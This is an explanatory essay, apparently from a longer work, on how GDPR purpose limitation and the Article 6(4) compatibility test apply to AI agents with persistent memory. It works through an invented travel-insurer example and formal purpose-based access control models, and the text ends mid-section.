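# Enforcing purpose limits on AI agents with persistent memory and broad tool access

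## What purpose limitation asks, and what an agent remembers

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that bars an organisation from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. The rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It binds the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

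AI agents make this rule hard to keep. An agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, which means sending requests to other programs, such as a database query, an email or a payment. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information they store in one session and can use in later ones. If a company runs one such agent for several kinds of work, the agent can use a fact that a customer gave for one of them in any of the others, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

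### The rule and its neighbours

Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible if safeguards are in place.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) covers both halves in detail. The Working Party, an EU advisory body, was interpreting the directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the wording on this point is almost the same in both. Its reading of the first half is strict. The controller must specify the purpose by the time it collects the data, in enough detail to tell which processing the purpose covers. "Marketing purposes" and "future research" will usually be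 too vague. A general assistant that stores facts about people to be more helpful seems to have the same problem.

The second half allows personal data to be used later for a different purpose if the new use is compatible with the purpose of collection. A use is compatible if it passes a legal test that weighs factors such as the link between the two purposes and what the person could reasonably expect. The Working Party saw the rule as a way to limit "mission creep" while still allowing some useful reuse.

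Three other principles in the same article are easy to confuse with purpose limitation. Suppose a customer tells her travel insurer that she takes epilepsy medication while claiming for treatment abroad. Data minimisation limits the data the insurer may hold to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purposes. Storage limitation restricts how long it may keep the data in a form that identifies her. The security principle requires it to guard against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. The insurer could comply with all three if it needs the fact to settle the claim, deletes it once the claim is over, and lets only its own systems read it. Using the same fact to price her next policy would still raise the question of whether that use is compatible with the purpose for which the insurer collected it.

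The principles depend on one another. A controller cannot work out which data are necessary or how long to keep them until it has fixed a purpose, which is why the Working Party put purpose first. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. An insurer that cannot show what data its agent used and for what purpose still has a compliance problem, even if the agent never misuses a medical record.

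The law may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on simplifying the data protection rules, but the present wording remains in force.

### How an agent works and what it keeps

A language model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, describe its apparent memory as the application repeatedly giving the model stored notes. They distinguish what the model learned in training, what is in its current context, and what the application stores for later. The company can usually search this stored material, which may closely resemble an ordinary database of personal information and carry the same legal duties.

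Agents use those notes in a loop. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) the standard reference on the subject. The loop in the 2023 paper runs roughly as follows. The agent retrieves records from long-term memory into its context. The model reasons over them and proposes an action. The agent carries out the action, such as emailing a hospital, and observes the result. It may then write to long-term memory before the cycle starts again.

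Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put this into formulas. Leaving out the index for multiple agents, retrieval and action are

$$m_t = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent currently observes, $Q$ is the task, $m_t$ is what the retrieval function $R$ returns, and $a_t$ is the action that the agent's policy $\pi$ produces. Writing takes two steps:

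$$\mathcal{M}^{\text{form}}_{t+1} = F(\mathcal{M}_t, \phi_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_{t+1} = E(\mathcal{M}^{\text{form}}_{t+1})$$

Here $\phi_t$ is what the step produced, such as a tool's output or the model's reasoning. $F$ extracts the parts worth keeping, and $E$ merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and drops what seems useless.

By this account, $F$ selects information as "worth keeping" if it has "potential future utility". This is a problem because the law requires the controller to name a use before collecting data, while a memory built this way keeps information because a use may turn up.

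An agent also stores information that nobody deliberately gave it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists routes into memory besides explicit user instructions, including automatic summaries of conversations, observations of the agent's surroundings, and memory shared by other agents.

Short-term memory, or working memory, holds what the agent needs for the task in hand. A bigger context window enlarges it without making it persistent, since, as Lin and colleagues point out, the contents do not automatically carry over to later sessions. Long-term memory comes in kinds that researchers borrowed from the psychologist Endel Tulving:

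- **Semantic memory** holds facts: this customer takes epilepsy medication.
- **Episodic memory** holds events: on this date the agent handled her claim, and these were the steps.
- **Procedural memory** holds ways of doing things, such as how to check a hospital invoice. Some of it is in the model's weights and the agent's code, and in long-running agents much of it takes the form of reusable skills, checklists and scripts, as *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes.

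These categories classify memories by type but don't record why the information was obtained. A semantic record can obscure that purpose more than an episodic one. For example, shortening "She told us during a claim that she takes epilepsy medication" to "takes epilepsy medication" removes the hint about why the information was collected.

How a company organizes an agent's memory also matters. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, describes designs ranging from a single large repository, from which the agent picks what it will use at any given time, to memory that the controller divides by processing activity, case and user. As an example of what can go wrong in an undivided memory, the authority describes login credentials that a user supplied for one purpose and that are still there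 when a task with another purpose calls for credentials.

### A travel insurer with one agent

The invented insurer from the earlier example has chosen the single repository and uses one agent for claims, renewal pricing, marketing and fraud checks. The agent's persistent memory contains four memory records (single stored items) from its dealings with the customer.

| Record | Content | How the agent got it | Collection purpose |
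|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | She takes epilepsy medication | She said so during a claim | Settling the claim |
| M2 | Her home address | She gave it when she bought the policy | Sending policy documents |
| M3 | Her sister is pregnant | The agent read it in an email attached to the claim | None of its own; it arrived with the claim |
| M4 | She prefers calls after six | She said so on a sales call | Arranging sales calls |

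The collection purpose is the reason the insurer first obtained the information. The table includes it for the reader, but the agent's memory does not record it. M1 and M3 contain health data, one of the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly. M3 is about a woman who may never have heard of the insurer.

Some months later the insurer gives the agent four tasks: reopen the claim (T1), price the renewal of her policy (T2), choose cruise offers to send her (T3), and investigate a suspicion that the claim was false (T4). Each has its own task purpose, meaning the purpose of what the agent is doing at the time. Retrieval determines which of the four records reach the model in each task.

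### Retrieval by similarity

The usual method starts by turning every memory record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts on related subjects get lists that point in similar directions. The system does the same to the current query and measures the angle between the two:

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

It then gives the model the $k$ records with the highest values. According to *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), this rests on the hypothesis that a memory's relevance is the same as its similarity in meaning.

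Many systems add other signals. *Generative Agents* (2023), a project that simulated human behaviour with language models, scored each memory as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the cosine above. Recency decays exponentially, and importance is a language model's rating of the memory's "poignancy" from 1 to 10. The system rescales each signal to between 0 and 1, and the released code gives each a weight of 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) instead names plain vector similarity as the most widely adopted baseline, and notes that it treats all entries as interchangeable.

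For purpose limitation, it hardly matters which is more common. In T2, pricing the renewal, M1 might score 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.1 (all values here are made up), because it is a few months old but serious and close to the subject of insurance risk. M4 is recent, trivial and off the subject, so it might score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.2. M1 therefore goes to the model first. M1 would still score 2.1 if she had disclosed her medication on a renewal form, knowing that the insurer would use it to set her price, because the score doesn't take into account why a record was collected. The importance term may even make this worse, since a model prompted to rate poignancy will probably rate an illness or a pregnancy well above a preferred hour for phone calls.

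Hu and colleagues' definitions leave room for a purpose check in $R$. They allow the memory $\mathcal{M}_t$ any structure, so a record could carry its purpose with it, and the task $Q$ can include external constraints. The ordinary scoring schemes don't contain such a check. Writing a record's origin into its text ("told us during a claim") doesn't add one, because the embedding treats those words as more content to match.

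Some agents don't select memories at all. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that the most widely deployed assistants with memory put every stored memory into the context. The simulated Letta system in *TriggerBench* (2026) combined both approaches, with a searchable archive and a core memory of up to 2,000 characters included in every prompt. If M1 were stored in such a core memory, it would be in the prompt when the model chose cruises.

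*PersistBench* tried similarity thresholds from 0 to 0.6 and found that stricter thresholds reduced leakage of memories from one area of life into another but caused more failures on tasks where a memory would have helped. This would be expected if similarity and appropriateness are different things. A stricter threshold can keep M3 out of T2, but M1 is close to the subject of pricing and would be among the last memories excluded.

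Researchers also criticize retrieval by similarity because it misses useful records. *Keep It InMind* (2026) shows that a memory can be essential to a query without resembling it. In an example from *Jetriever* (2026), an agent recalls a user's nut allergy when asked about it but fails to use it when suggesting a recipe. The proposed solution is to retrieve records by usefulness. This is plainly better for a cook with an allergy, but it sharpens the conflict for the insurer, because M1 is useful for pricing and a retriever that is good at finding useful records will find it more reliably.

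### Which reuses look troubling

Philosophers have terms for what the score leaves out. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the context it came from. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists five things such a norm must specify: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, its type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it is passed on (such as consent or notice). When M1 goes from claims to pricing, the person and the type of information stay the same, but the receiver's role and the condition change. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this "contextual migration" and applies it to AI memory, but cautions that the legal idea of a purpose does not map exactly onto Nissenbaum's theory.

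The AEPD suggests a simpler way to begin, which is to imagine people doing the agent's work. A claims handler might walk over to the pricing desk and mention a customer's epilepsy medication. The customer disclosed it to get a claim paid, and now she may pay more for her insurance as a result. The insurer can defend this, because medical history does affect the risk it is pricing. But it could ask her for that information directly, so that she would know how it would be used.

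If the same handler reopened the claim (T1), they would need M1 and nobody would object. Using M3 would be odd even then, because the sister's pregnancy has no bearing on the customer's treatment, even though the email came with the claim.

Using M3 in the marketing department (T3) would be unpleasant. A family cruise offer timed for the new baby would use one woman's pregnancy to sell a holiday to another. Using M1 would be awkward even if the intent were kind. A cruise with a good medical centre on board might suit the customer, but she would learn from the offer that whoever picks the brochures knows about her epilepsy.

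Fraud (T4) is harder to judge. Her address or medication might contradict something in the claim, so the insurer has a serious reason to look, and it can't reasonably ask a suspected fraudster for permission first. But an honest customer would find that what she confided to get help had become evidence against her.

In the case of M4, if the agent reopens the claim and rings her about it after six, it is using sales data for claims handling. That is as clear a change of purpose as any of the others, though she would probably be grateful.

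## The legal test for compatible use, and which parts a machine can apply

Article 6(4) of the GDPR governs whether the insurer's agent may use M1, the record of the customer's epilepsy medication, outside her claim. It gives a non-exhaustive list of five factors that a controller must take into account when it wants to reuse personal data for a new purpose. A program can check some of them by reading a field in a database. Others need an estimate, or a judgement on which lawyers could disagree.

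Conaty notes in *Subjects' data and GDPR* that little guidance on the test has appeared since the GDPR and that earlier guidance may still apply. The main earlier guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion. The Working Party urged legislators to include its list of factors in the new regulation, and Article 6(4) follows that list closely.

### When the test applies

The clearest worked example is the Court of Justice of the EU's 2022 judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server failure in April 2018. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct the errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told the company he had accessed its data on around 322,000 people.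 The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forint (about €248,000) for breaching both purpose limitation and storage limitation.

The Court held that anything a controller does with data after collecting them, including copying them into a new database, is "further processing". The compatibility test applies only if the purpose has changed. The new use must then have a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" to the original purpose and stay within what customers could legitimately expect.

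The Court thought that Digi's tests had such a link, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers had signed up for. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive or that the copying in itself had harmed anyone. The Court left the final decision to the Hungarian court, but held that storage limitation forbids keeping such a copy longer than the tests require, and that Digi's oversight did not excuse doing so.

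By this reasoning, an agent carries out further processing every time it writes to persistent memory, even if it only copies M1 from the claims file. A program enforcing the rule would first compare the collection purpose with the task purpose. If they are the same, it doesn't need to test compatibility.

### The five factors

The link between the two purposes looks like the easiest factor to automate. The program needs a collection purpose on each memory record, a declared task purpose, and a table of how each pair of purposes relates. The insurer's records have three collection purposes (settling the claim, sending policy documents and arranging sales calls) and its agent has four task purposes, which makes twelve pairs. In one pair the two purposes are the same, and a person would have to judge the other eleven before the program could use the table.

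The Working Party advised against relying on the wording of the purposes, which a developer might have a program compare to save that work. A formal assessment checks the new use against the controller's written purposes, while a substantive one considers how people understand those purposes in context. The Working Party preferred the substantive assessment, partly because formal checking encourages controllers to write their purposes in ever more legalistic ways.

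The context of collection includes the person's relationship with the controller and what she could reasonably expect. Much of this is a matter of record: the channel she used, the notice she saw, whether a law or contract obliged her to answer, and any promise of confidentiality. An agent could store these facts with M1. A survey or a language model could then estimate what most customers would expect.

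Whether an expectation is reasonable remains a judgement, which depends on how much choice the person had. The Working Party wanted a stricter assessment where people had little freedom to refuse. A claimant, for example, may not get paid if she withholds her medical details. The Working Party also thought some services, such as diaries and life-logging apps, could lead people to expect stricter confidentiality. An assistant that remembers its users' conversations seems to be one of these services.

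A machine can look up the nature of the data if each record is labelled with a category. More sensitive data leaves less room for compatible use. Article 6(4) singles out special category data and data about criminal convictions. The Working Party added others, such as location data and communications, and suggested extra care with children and vulnerable people.

Assigning the category is an estimate, however. "Takes epilepsy medication" is clearly health data. It is less clear whether "has given up driving" is, though someone who knows about epilepsy might take it as a hint. Even if a use of health data passes the compatibility test, the insurer also needs one of the specific grounds in Article 9 of the GDPR.

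To assess the consequences for the customer, the program needs to know what the agent will do with the record. The type of action, such as quoting a price or refusing a claim, is a lookup. The size of the effect is sometimes easy to estimate. For the renewal (T2), the insurer could calculate

$$\Delta = \text{price}(x, \text{M1}) - \text{price}(x)$$

where $x$ is everything else it knows about the customer. If $\Delta$ were €80 a year, that would be a fair measure of what the reuse costs her. One snag is that the calculation itself uses M1 for pricing, so the insurer would do better to run it on invented customers.

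The Working Party also counted consequences that have no numerical measure, such as the distress of losing control over personal information. Assessing that distress takes judgement, and so does deciding whether the controller could achieve its aim in a less harmful way, another factor the Working Party considered.

A program can check whether the insurer has encrypted or pseudonymised a record, set a deletion date, or sent the customer a notice with a chance to opt out, but assessing these safeguards is harder. The Working Party accepted that such measures could compensate for a change of purpose. It gave particular attention to functional separation, which means ensuring that nobody can use the data to make decisions about the individuals concerned. An insurer could do this when counting how many claimants have epilepsy, but not when pricing one customer's policy, marketing to her or checking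 her for fraud, because those tasks require decisions about her.

Article 6(4) gives the factors no weights. In *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the law firm Bird & Bird treats them as examples and suggests that satisfying even one may be enough. This is hard to reconcile with *Digi*, where the Court considered the link, expectations, sensitivity, harm and safeguards together. The Working Party also wanted a cumulative assessment, in which strength on one factor could offset weakness on another.

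A developer could imitate the test with a weighted sum of its factors, like the scores agents use for retrieval, but the weights would only reflect the developer's own legal opinion. The list of factors is also open-ended, so there would be no guarantee that the program had all the relevant facts.

The Working Party also sorted cases by how obvious the answer is, an approach that would be easier to automate. In its example, a shop that delivers organic vegetable boxes can use a customer's address for the weekly delivery without any analysis. It needs more analysis before using her purchase history to offer her dairy products, or passing her details to a nearby organic butcher. Secretly giving bigger discounts to customers with Windows PCs than to those with Apple computers is obviously incompatible.

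A program could allow the obviously compatible uses, refuse the obviously incompatible ones, and refer the rest to a person. Whether this is practical depends on how many tasks must be referred, because an agent that often stops to ask an employee a legal question won't save the insurer much work.

### Uses that skip the weighing

A controller doesn't need to weigh the factors if the person consents to the new purpose. This is a change from the old directive, under which the Working Party thought fresh consent could help to compensate for a change of purpose but could not by itself legitimise an incompatible use. To apply the current rule, a program would need a record of what the customer agreed to, when, and whether she has since withdrawn her consent. The program can look this up, but deciding whether she had a real choice takes judgement, especially if the insurer would refuse to renew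 her policy unless she consented.

The controller can also skip the test if EU or national law provides for the new use, as long as that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the interests listed in Article 23(1). These include preventing and detecting crime. The program can store a reference to the statute, but a lawyer would have to decide which situations the statute covers.

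Article 5(1)(b) presumes that research, statistics and public-interest archiving are compatible purposes. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility* describes a continuing debate over whether the Article 6(4) test also applies to them.

The UK has moved further towards fixed lists. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Article 8A into the UK GDPR. The new article keeps the five factors with small changes, and then requires controllers to treat certain uses as compatible:

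- uses to which the person has consented, for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose;
- research, statistics and public-interest archiving that meet the conditions of Article 84B;
- processing to ensure or demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles;
- uses that meet a condition in Annex 2, a list that ministers can extend by regulations;
- uses that are necessary for certain public interests and that legislation or another rule of law authorises.

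Article 8A is stricter about data that the controller collected on the basis of consent. Neither weighing the factors nor the research exemption can make a new use of such data compatible. The controller needs fresh consent unless the new use serves compliance, or falls under one of the last two items in the list and the controller cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent. This makes the rule easier to program. If each memory record also stored the legal basis for collection, the program could refuse many reuses without weighing the factors.

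The EU may change its own rule through the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments behind the Council's October 2026 announcement. The European Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025. According to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, it would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time and make reuse for research automatically compatible. That would settle the debate that PANELFIT describes.

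The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the broad definition of research would let companies present large-scale commercial work, including AI development, as research. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, keeps the automatic compatibility but makes it subject to safeguards. A paper from the Council's presidency also keeps it, but proposes to define research by principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results.

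None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU has its position, but according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and ePrivacy parts of the package. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks after disagreements within its largest group, the EPP.

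The research rule would not affect the insurer's four tasks, since none of them is research. But who can label a task as research would matter a great deal, because a program following the rule would skip the weighing for every record used in a task with that label.

### M1 in the insurer's four tasks

No court has ruled on a case like the insurer's, so the last column of this table is only an estimate. M1 is health data in every row, which counts against reuse.

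| Task | Link with settling the claim | What the customer would expect | Possible consequences | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: reopen the claim | Same purpose | Use of her medical details | Payment or refusal | No test needed |
| T2: price the renewal | Partial; both concern her travel insurance | That the claim might affect her price, but probably not this detail from it | A higher price | Probably incompatible |
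| T3: choose cruise offers | Very weak | No use of her medical details | Distress, unwanted offers | Incompatible |
| T4: investigate the claim | Close; checking a claim is part of settling it | Some checking | Refusal, an accusation of fraud | Probably compatible for this claim |

T1 raises no question of compatibility, but the insurer still needs a reason to keep M1 after settling the claim. The possibility that somebody will reopen the claim might justify keeping the record for a while, but after *Digi*, forgetting to delete it would not.

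T2 is the most arguable. The insurer could point out that customers generally know a claim may affect their renewal price, and the Working Party took customary practice into account. But knowing that she made a claim is different from knowing what medication she takes. An agent that stored the two facts separately could use the claim in pricing and leave out the medication. The reuse is also harder to justify because asking her directly would be less intrusive.

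In T3, an insurer uses a medical record to sell cruises. The Working Party wanted further analysis before a vegetable shop used a purchase history to advertise dairy products. The insurer's purposes are less closely linked than the shop's, and its data is much more sensitive. The insurer could safely give its agent a standing rule never to use health data from claims in marketing.

The answer for T4 depends on how far the investigation goes. Someone who claims for medical treatment can expect the insurer to check that the treatment took place, but she has less reason to expect the agent to add her epilepsy to a fraud profile it consults whenever she buys a policy. A program that records both tasks as "fraud prevention" cannot distinguish them.

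The insurer could have a lawyer decide T2 and T4 in advance for each combination of collection purpose, type of data and task purpose. The program would then apply those decisions. The Working Party called for case-by-case assessment, but it also accepted "rules of thumb" based on what a reasonable person would find acceptable. The stored decisions would sometimes be wrong. For example, a customer might mention her medication during a claim and, in the same call, ask the insurer to take it into account at renewal. A rule against using claims data for pricing would block the use she requested.

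### Purposes that permit everything

So far M1's collection purpose has been "settling the claim". If the insurer had instead written "providing and improving our insurance services", a program comparing purposes would treat the claim, the renewal and the fraud check as part of the original purpose and would not apply the five factors. With a slightly broader wording, such as "assisting our customers", it would allow the cruise offers too.

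The Working Party allowed an overall purpose to cover several related operations, but not ones only remotely related to the original purpose. Stating vague or misleading purposes does not let a controller do whatever it likes, because the real purpose then has to be reconstructed from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. A court can do this, but a program that compares purposes has only the text it was given, so it would approve every use and log each one as compliant.

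In January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned of a risk that organisations will set purposes broad enough to cover every operation an AI agent might perform. The warning appears in the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* of its report on agentic AI. The report's summary links the risk to general-purpose agents and open-ended tasks, and ICO staff list it among the "novel" risks. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the report is early thinking, not formal guidance.

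The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing, including the collection of information while the agent is running. It also says that organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", but the memory designs described by Hu and colleagues keep information for that reason.

One rough test of whether a purpose is detailed enough to meet the Working Party's demand is to list the tasks an agent could plausibly receive and count how many the purpose rules out. "Settling this customer's claim" rules out pricing and marketing, while "assisting our customers" rules out none of the insurer's four tasks, which suggests it is too broad.

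Purposes can also be too narrow. If "checking the hospital invoice" and "paying the hospital" were separate purposes, the agent would face a compatibility question halfway through an ordinary claim. Purpose hierarchies let the insurer specify that both are part of settling the claim.

### Whether the principle fits agents at all

Some lawyers think drafting purposes better won't solve the problem. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026), in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, see a "profound and growing mismatch" between autonomous agents and the law. They note that agents can pursue open-ended objectives, learn from their surroundings and revise their own goals. If nobody can determine in advance what an agent will intend to do, they argue, consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete".

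About two weeks earlier, Hahn and Alva (2026) had argued nearly the opposite in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*. They reject "AI exceptionalism" and find that regulators in several countries apply familiar privacy principles to AI. They agree that a phrase like "assist the user" can become permission to do nearly anything. They propose turning purposes into technical limits on which tools an agent can call, which data and memories it can use, and whether information can move between contexts. The system would also need to determine when to ask the user for confirmation.

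The disagreement is partly about whose purpose counts, which under the GDPR is the controller's. When the insurer's agent prices a renewal and decides on its own to search old claims, the insurer can have a purpose for the task without having predicted that step. But it must have either prevented the search or assessed whether the use is compatible. The ICO likewise says that an agent's autonomy doesn't remove the organisation's responsibility for how it uses data.

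Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen have a stronger case for a general assistant. The insurer can list four tasks, but the provider of an assistant that handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments can't list everything its user will ask for next year. It still has to specify its purposes by the time it collects the data. The compatibility test allows for uses that nobody foresaw, but it compares them with the original purpose, which may be too vague here for a comparison. Hahn and Alva's limits would help only if somebody first divided the assistant's work into narrower purposes.

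Even for a company agent, setting the limits takes a lot of preparation. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* (2026), recommends assessing every data field an agent can reach before the agent is deployed. In her examples, a procurement agent might need only a supplier's risk score and not the full litigation files behind it, and a support agent might need only contact details and recent transactions related to the request. A machine can easily apply rules like these because a person has already judged which data the agent needs.

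Claims that big data had made purpose limitation and data minimisation unworkable predate agents. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) responds to those claims and concludes that the principles are not obsolete. It cites work showing that collecting more information about users brings diminishing returns in personalised search, and simulations in which search and recommendations still worked well after researchers had shuffled data between user profiles. Most of this evidence concerns using less data. It doesn't show that a system can reliably prevent data collected for one purpose from being used for another, and it comes from profiling and personalisation systems rather than agents.

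Biega and Finck identify four practical obstacles. The first two, the difficulty of measuring legal concepts and the lack of concrete guidelines, make most of the five factors hard to program. The third is that data minimisation can conflict with fairness, because holding less data may worsen the service for some groups more than others. Blocking M1 could cause a similar problem if customers with epilepsy then received less suitable travel advice. The fourth is that removing personal data from a trained model is expensive, though an insurer that keeps M1 as a separate memory record can at least find and delete it.

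The remaining obstacle is weak enforcement. Filling in the insurer's table of purposes takes eleven legal judgements, and each new task purpose adds at least three more. A company that doesn't expect an inspection has little reason to pay for them when it could declare a broad purpose such as "assisting our customers" and put its agent to work the same day.

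## Three formal definitions of using data for a purpose

The insurer's lawyers could decide in advance which reuses of M1, the record of the customer's epilepsy medication, are compatible. A program could apply their decisions only if it could determine the purpose of each use. But the agent's database request for M1 looks the same whether the agent is reopening the customer's claim or pricing her renewal. Computer scientists have defined purpose in three main ways: as a label on the request, as the plan behind an action, and as the context in which information passes from one party to another.

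### Purpose as a label

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that databases should treat privacy as a founding principle, as doctors do under the Hippocratic oath. Two of its ten principles amount to a purpose limit. The database must store the purposes for which personal data was collected alongside the data, and run only queries consistent with those purposes.

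They sketched a design for an online bookshop. One customer, Alice, wants the shop to forget her once her order is complete, so her records list only the purpose "purchase". Bob likes book recommendations, so his records list "purchase", "registration" and "recommendations". Each query also has a purpose. The database checks that the user may run queries for that purpose and that the purpose covers the columns requested. It then hides every row that doesn't list the query's purpose, so a query for recommendations returns Bob's books but not Alice's.

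If $L(d)$ is the set of purposes attached to a record $d$, a query with purpose $p$ can read $d$ only if $p \in L(d)$. For a record in an agent's memory, this set is a purpose label. If M1's label contained only "settling a claim", the agent could read M1 to reopen the claim (T1) but not to price the renewal (T2), choose cruise offers (T3) or investigate fraud (T4).

A flat list can't express that one purpose is part of another. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arranged purposes in a tree, where each purpose is a more specific version of the one above it. The insurer's tree might look like this:

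- Insurance business
  - Claims
    - Settling a claim
    - Checking a claim
  - Policies
    - Sending documents
    - Pricing renewals
  - Marketing
    - Sales calls
    - Cruise offers
  - Fraud profiling

Each label now has a set $L^+$ of allowed purposes and a set $L^-$ of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it, and prohibitions override permissions. The agent may read the record for task purpose $p$ only if

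$$p \in \bigcup_{a \in L^+} \text{Desc}(a) \quad \text{and} \quad p \notin \bigcup_{b \in L^-} \big(\text{Desc}(b) \cup \text{Anc}(b)\big)$$

where $\text{Desc}(x)$ contains $x$ and every purpose below it, and $\text{Anc}(x)$ contains $x$ and every purpose above it.

Ruling out the purposes above a prohibited one stops an agent from getting data for the prohibited purpose by declaring a broader one. Suppose the insurer allowed M2, the customer's address, for "insurance business" and prohibited it for "marketing". The agent could use the address to send documents, but it could not get the address by declaring the purpose "insurance business", because that purpose includes marketing.

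If M1's label allows "claims" and prohibits "marketing", the rule gives these results:

| Task | Declared purpose | Within an allowed purpose? | Ruled out by a prohibition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Settling a claim | Yes | No | Allowed |
| T2 | Pricing renewals | No | No | Refused |
| T3 | Cruise offers | No | Yes | Refused |
| T4, this claim only | Checking a claim | Yes | No | Allowed |
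| T4, a lasting profile | Fraud profiling | No | No | Refused |

These results match the likely legal answers, but only because a person put "checking a claim" under claims and "fraud profiling" somewhere else in the tree. The tree also doesn't protect against a label that allows the most general purpose and prohibits nothing. Byun and colleagues give an example of such a label, which permits every request.

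The check is fast enough to run on every memory record. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2004) encoded each set of purposes as a string of bits, so the test takes two bitwise AND operations.

A label can't control what happens after a legitimate read. In the bookshop example, Mallory, a customer service employee, tries to steal customers' email addresses. Customer service staff regularly read those addresses to answer questions about orders, so the label checks let the query through. Agrawal and colleagues suggested adding a detector for unusual queries, which might flag the department if it read more than 1,000 records in a day.

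An agent can bypass the label without bad intent. If it reads M1 to reopen the claim and then prices the renewal in the same session, M1 is still in its context, so the database has no new query to check. Byun and colleagues explicitly set aside this problem of information flow.

### Purpose as a plan

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) objected that such methods rely on intuition for the hardest step, deciding which purpose an action is for. They proposed that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

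Their main example is a hospital physician who sends a patient's X-ray to his private practice for analysis. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows this for treatment but not for profit. Whether he did it for treatment depends on what he could already see in the X-ray, what else he could have done, and how likely the analysis was to help.

To include such details, they describe the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty:

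$$m = \langle S, A, t, r_p, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of actions. The function $t$ gives the probability of each next state, and $r_p(s,a)$ is a score for how well action $a$ in state $s$ serves purpose $p$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. A strategy $\sigma$ chooses an action in every state, and its value from state $s$ is

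$$V(\sigma, s) = r_p(s, \sigma(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s, \sigma(s))(s') \, V(\sigma, s')$$

A strategy is optimal if no other has a higher value in any state. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant strategies, which continue to act when there is nothing left to gain. An action is for $p$ if someone chose it as part of one of the remaining strategies.

Suppose the insurer's agent reads M1, checks the hospital invoice, pays the claim, and then adds the customer's epilepsy to a fraud profile. If the payment scores 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the plan is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. Updating the profile adds nothing to the settlement, so a plan for settling the claim would stop after the payment. Updating the profile before paying would delay the payment by one step and reduce the value to $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. In both cases the update is not for settling the claim, and nobody has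 to decide where fraud profiling belongs in a tree to reach this result.

An auditor, however, sees a log of actions and not the plan. Let $B_\ell$ be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log $\ell$, and $N_p$ the set that an optimal, non-redundant plan for $p$ could produce. The auditor can conclude that someone broke a rule to act only for $p$ if

$$B_\ell \cap N_p = \varnothing$$

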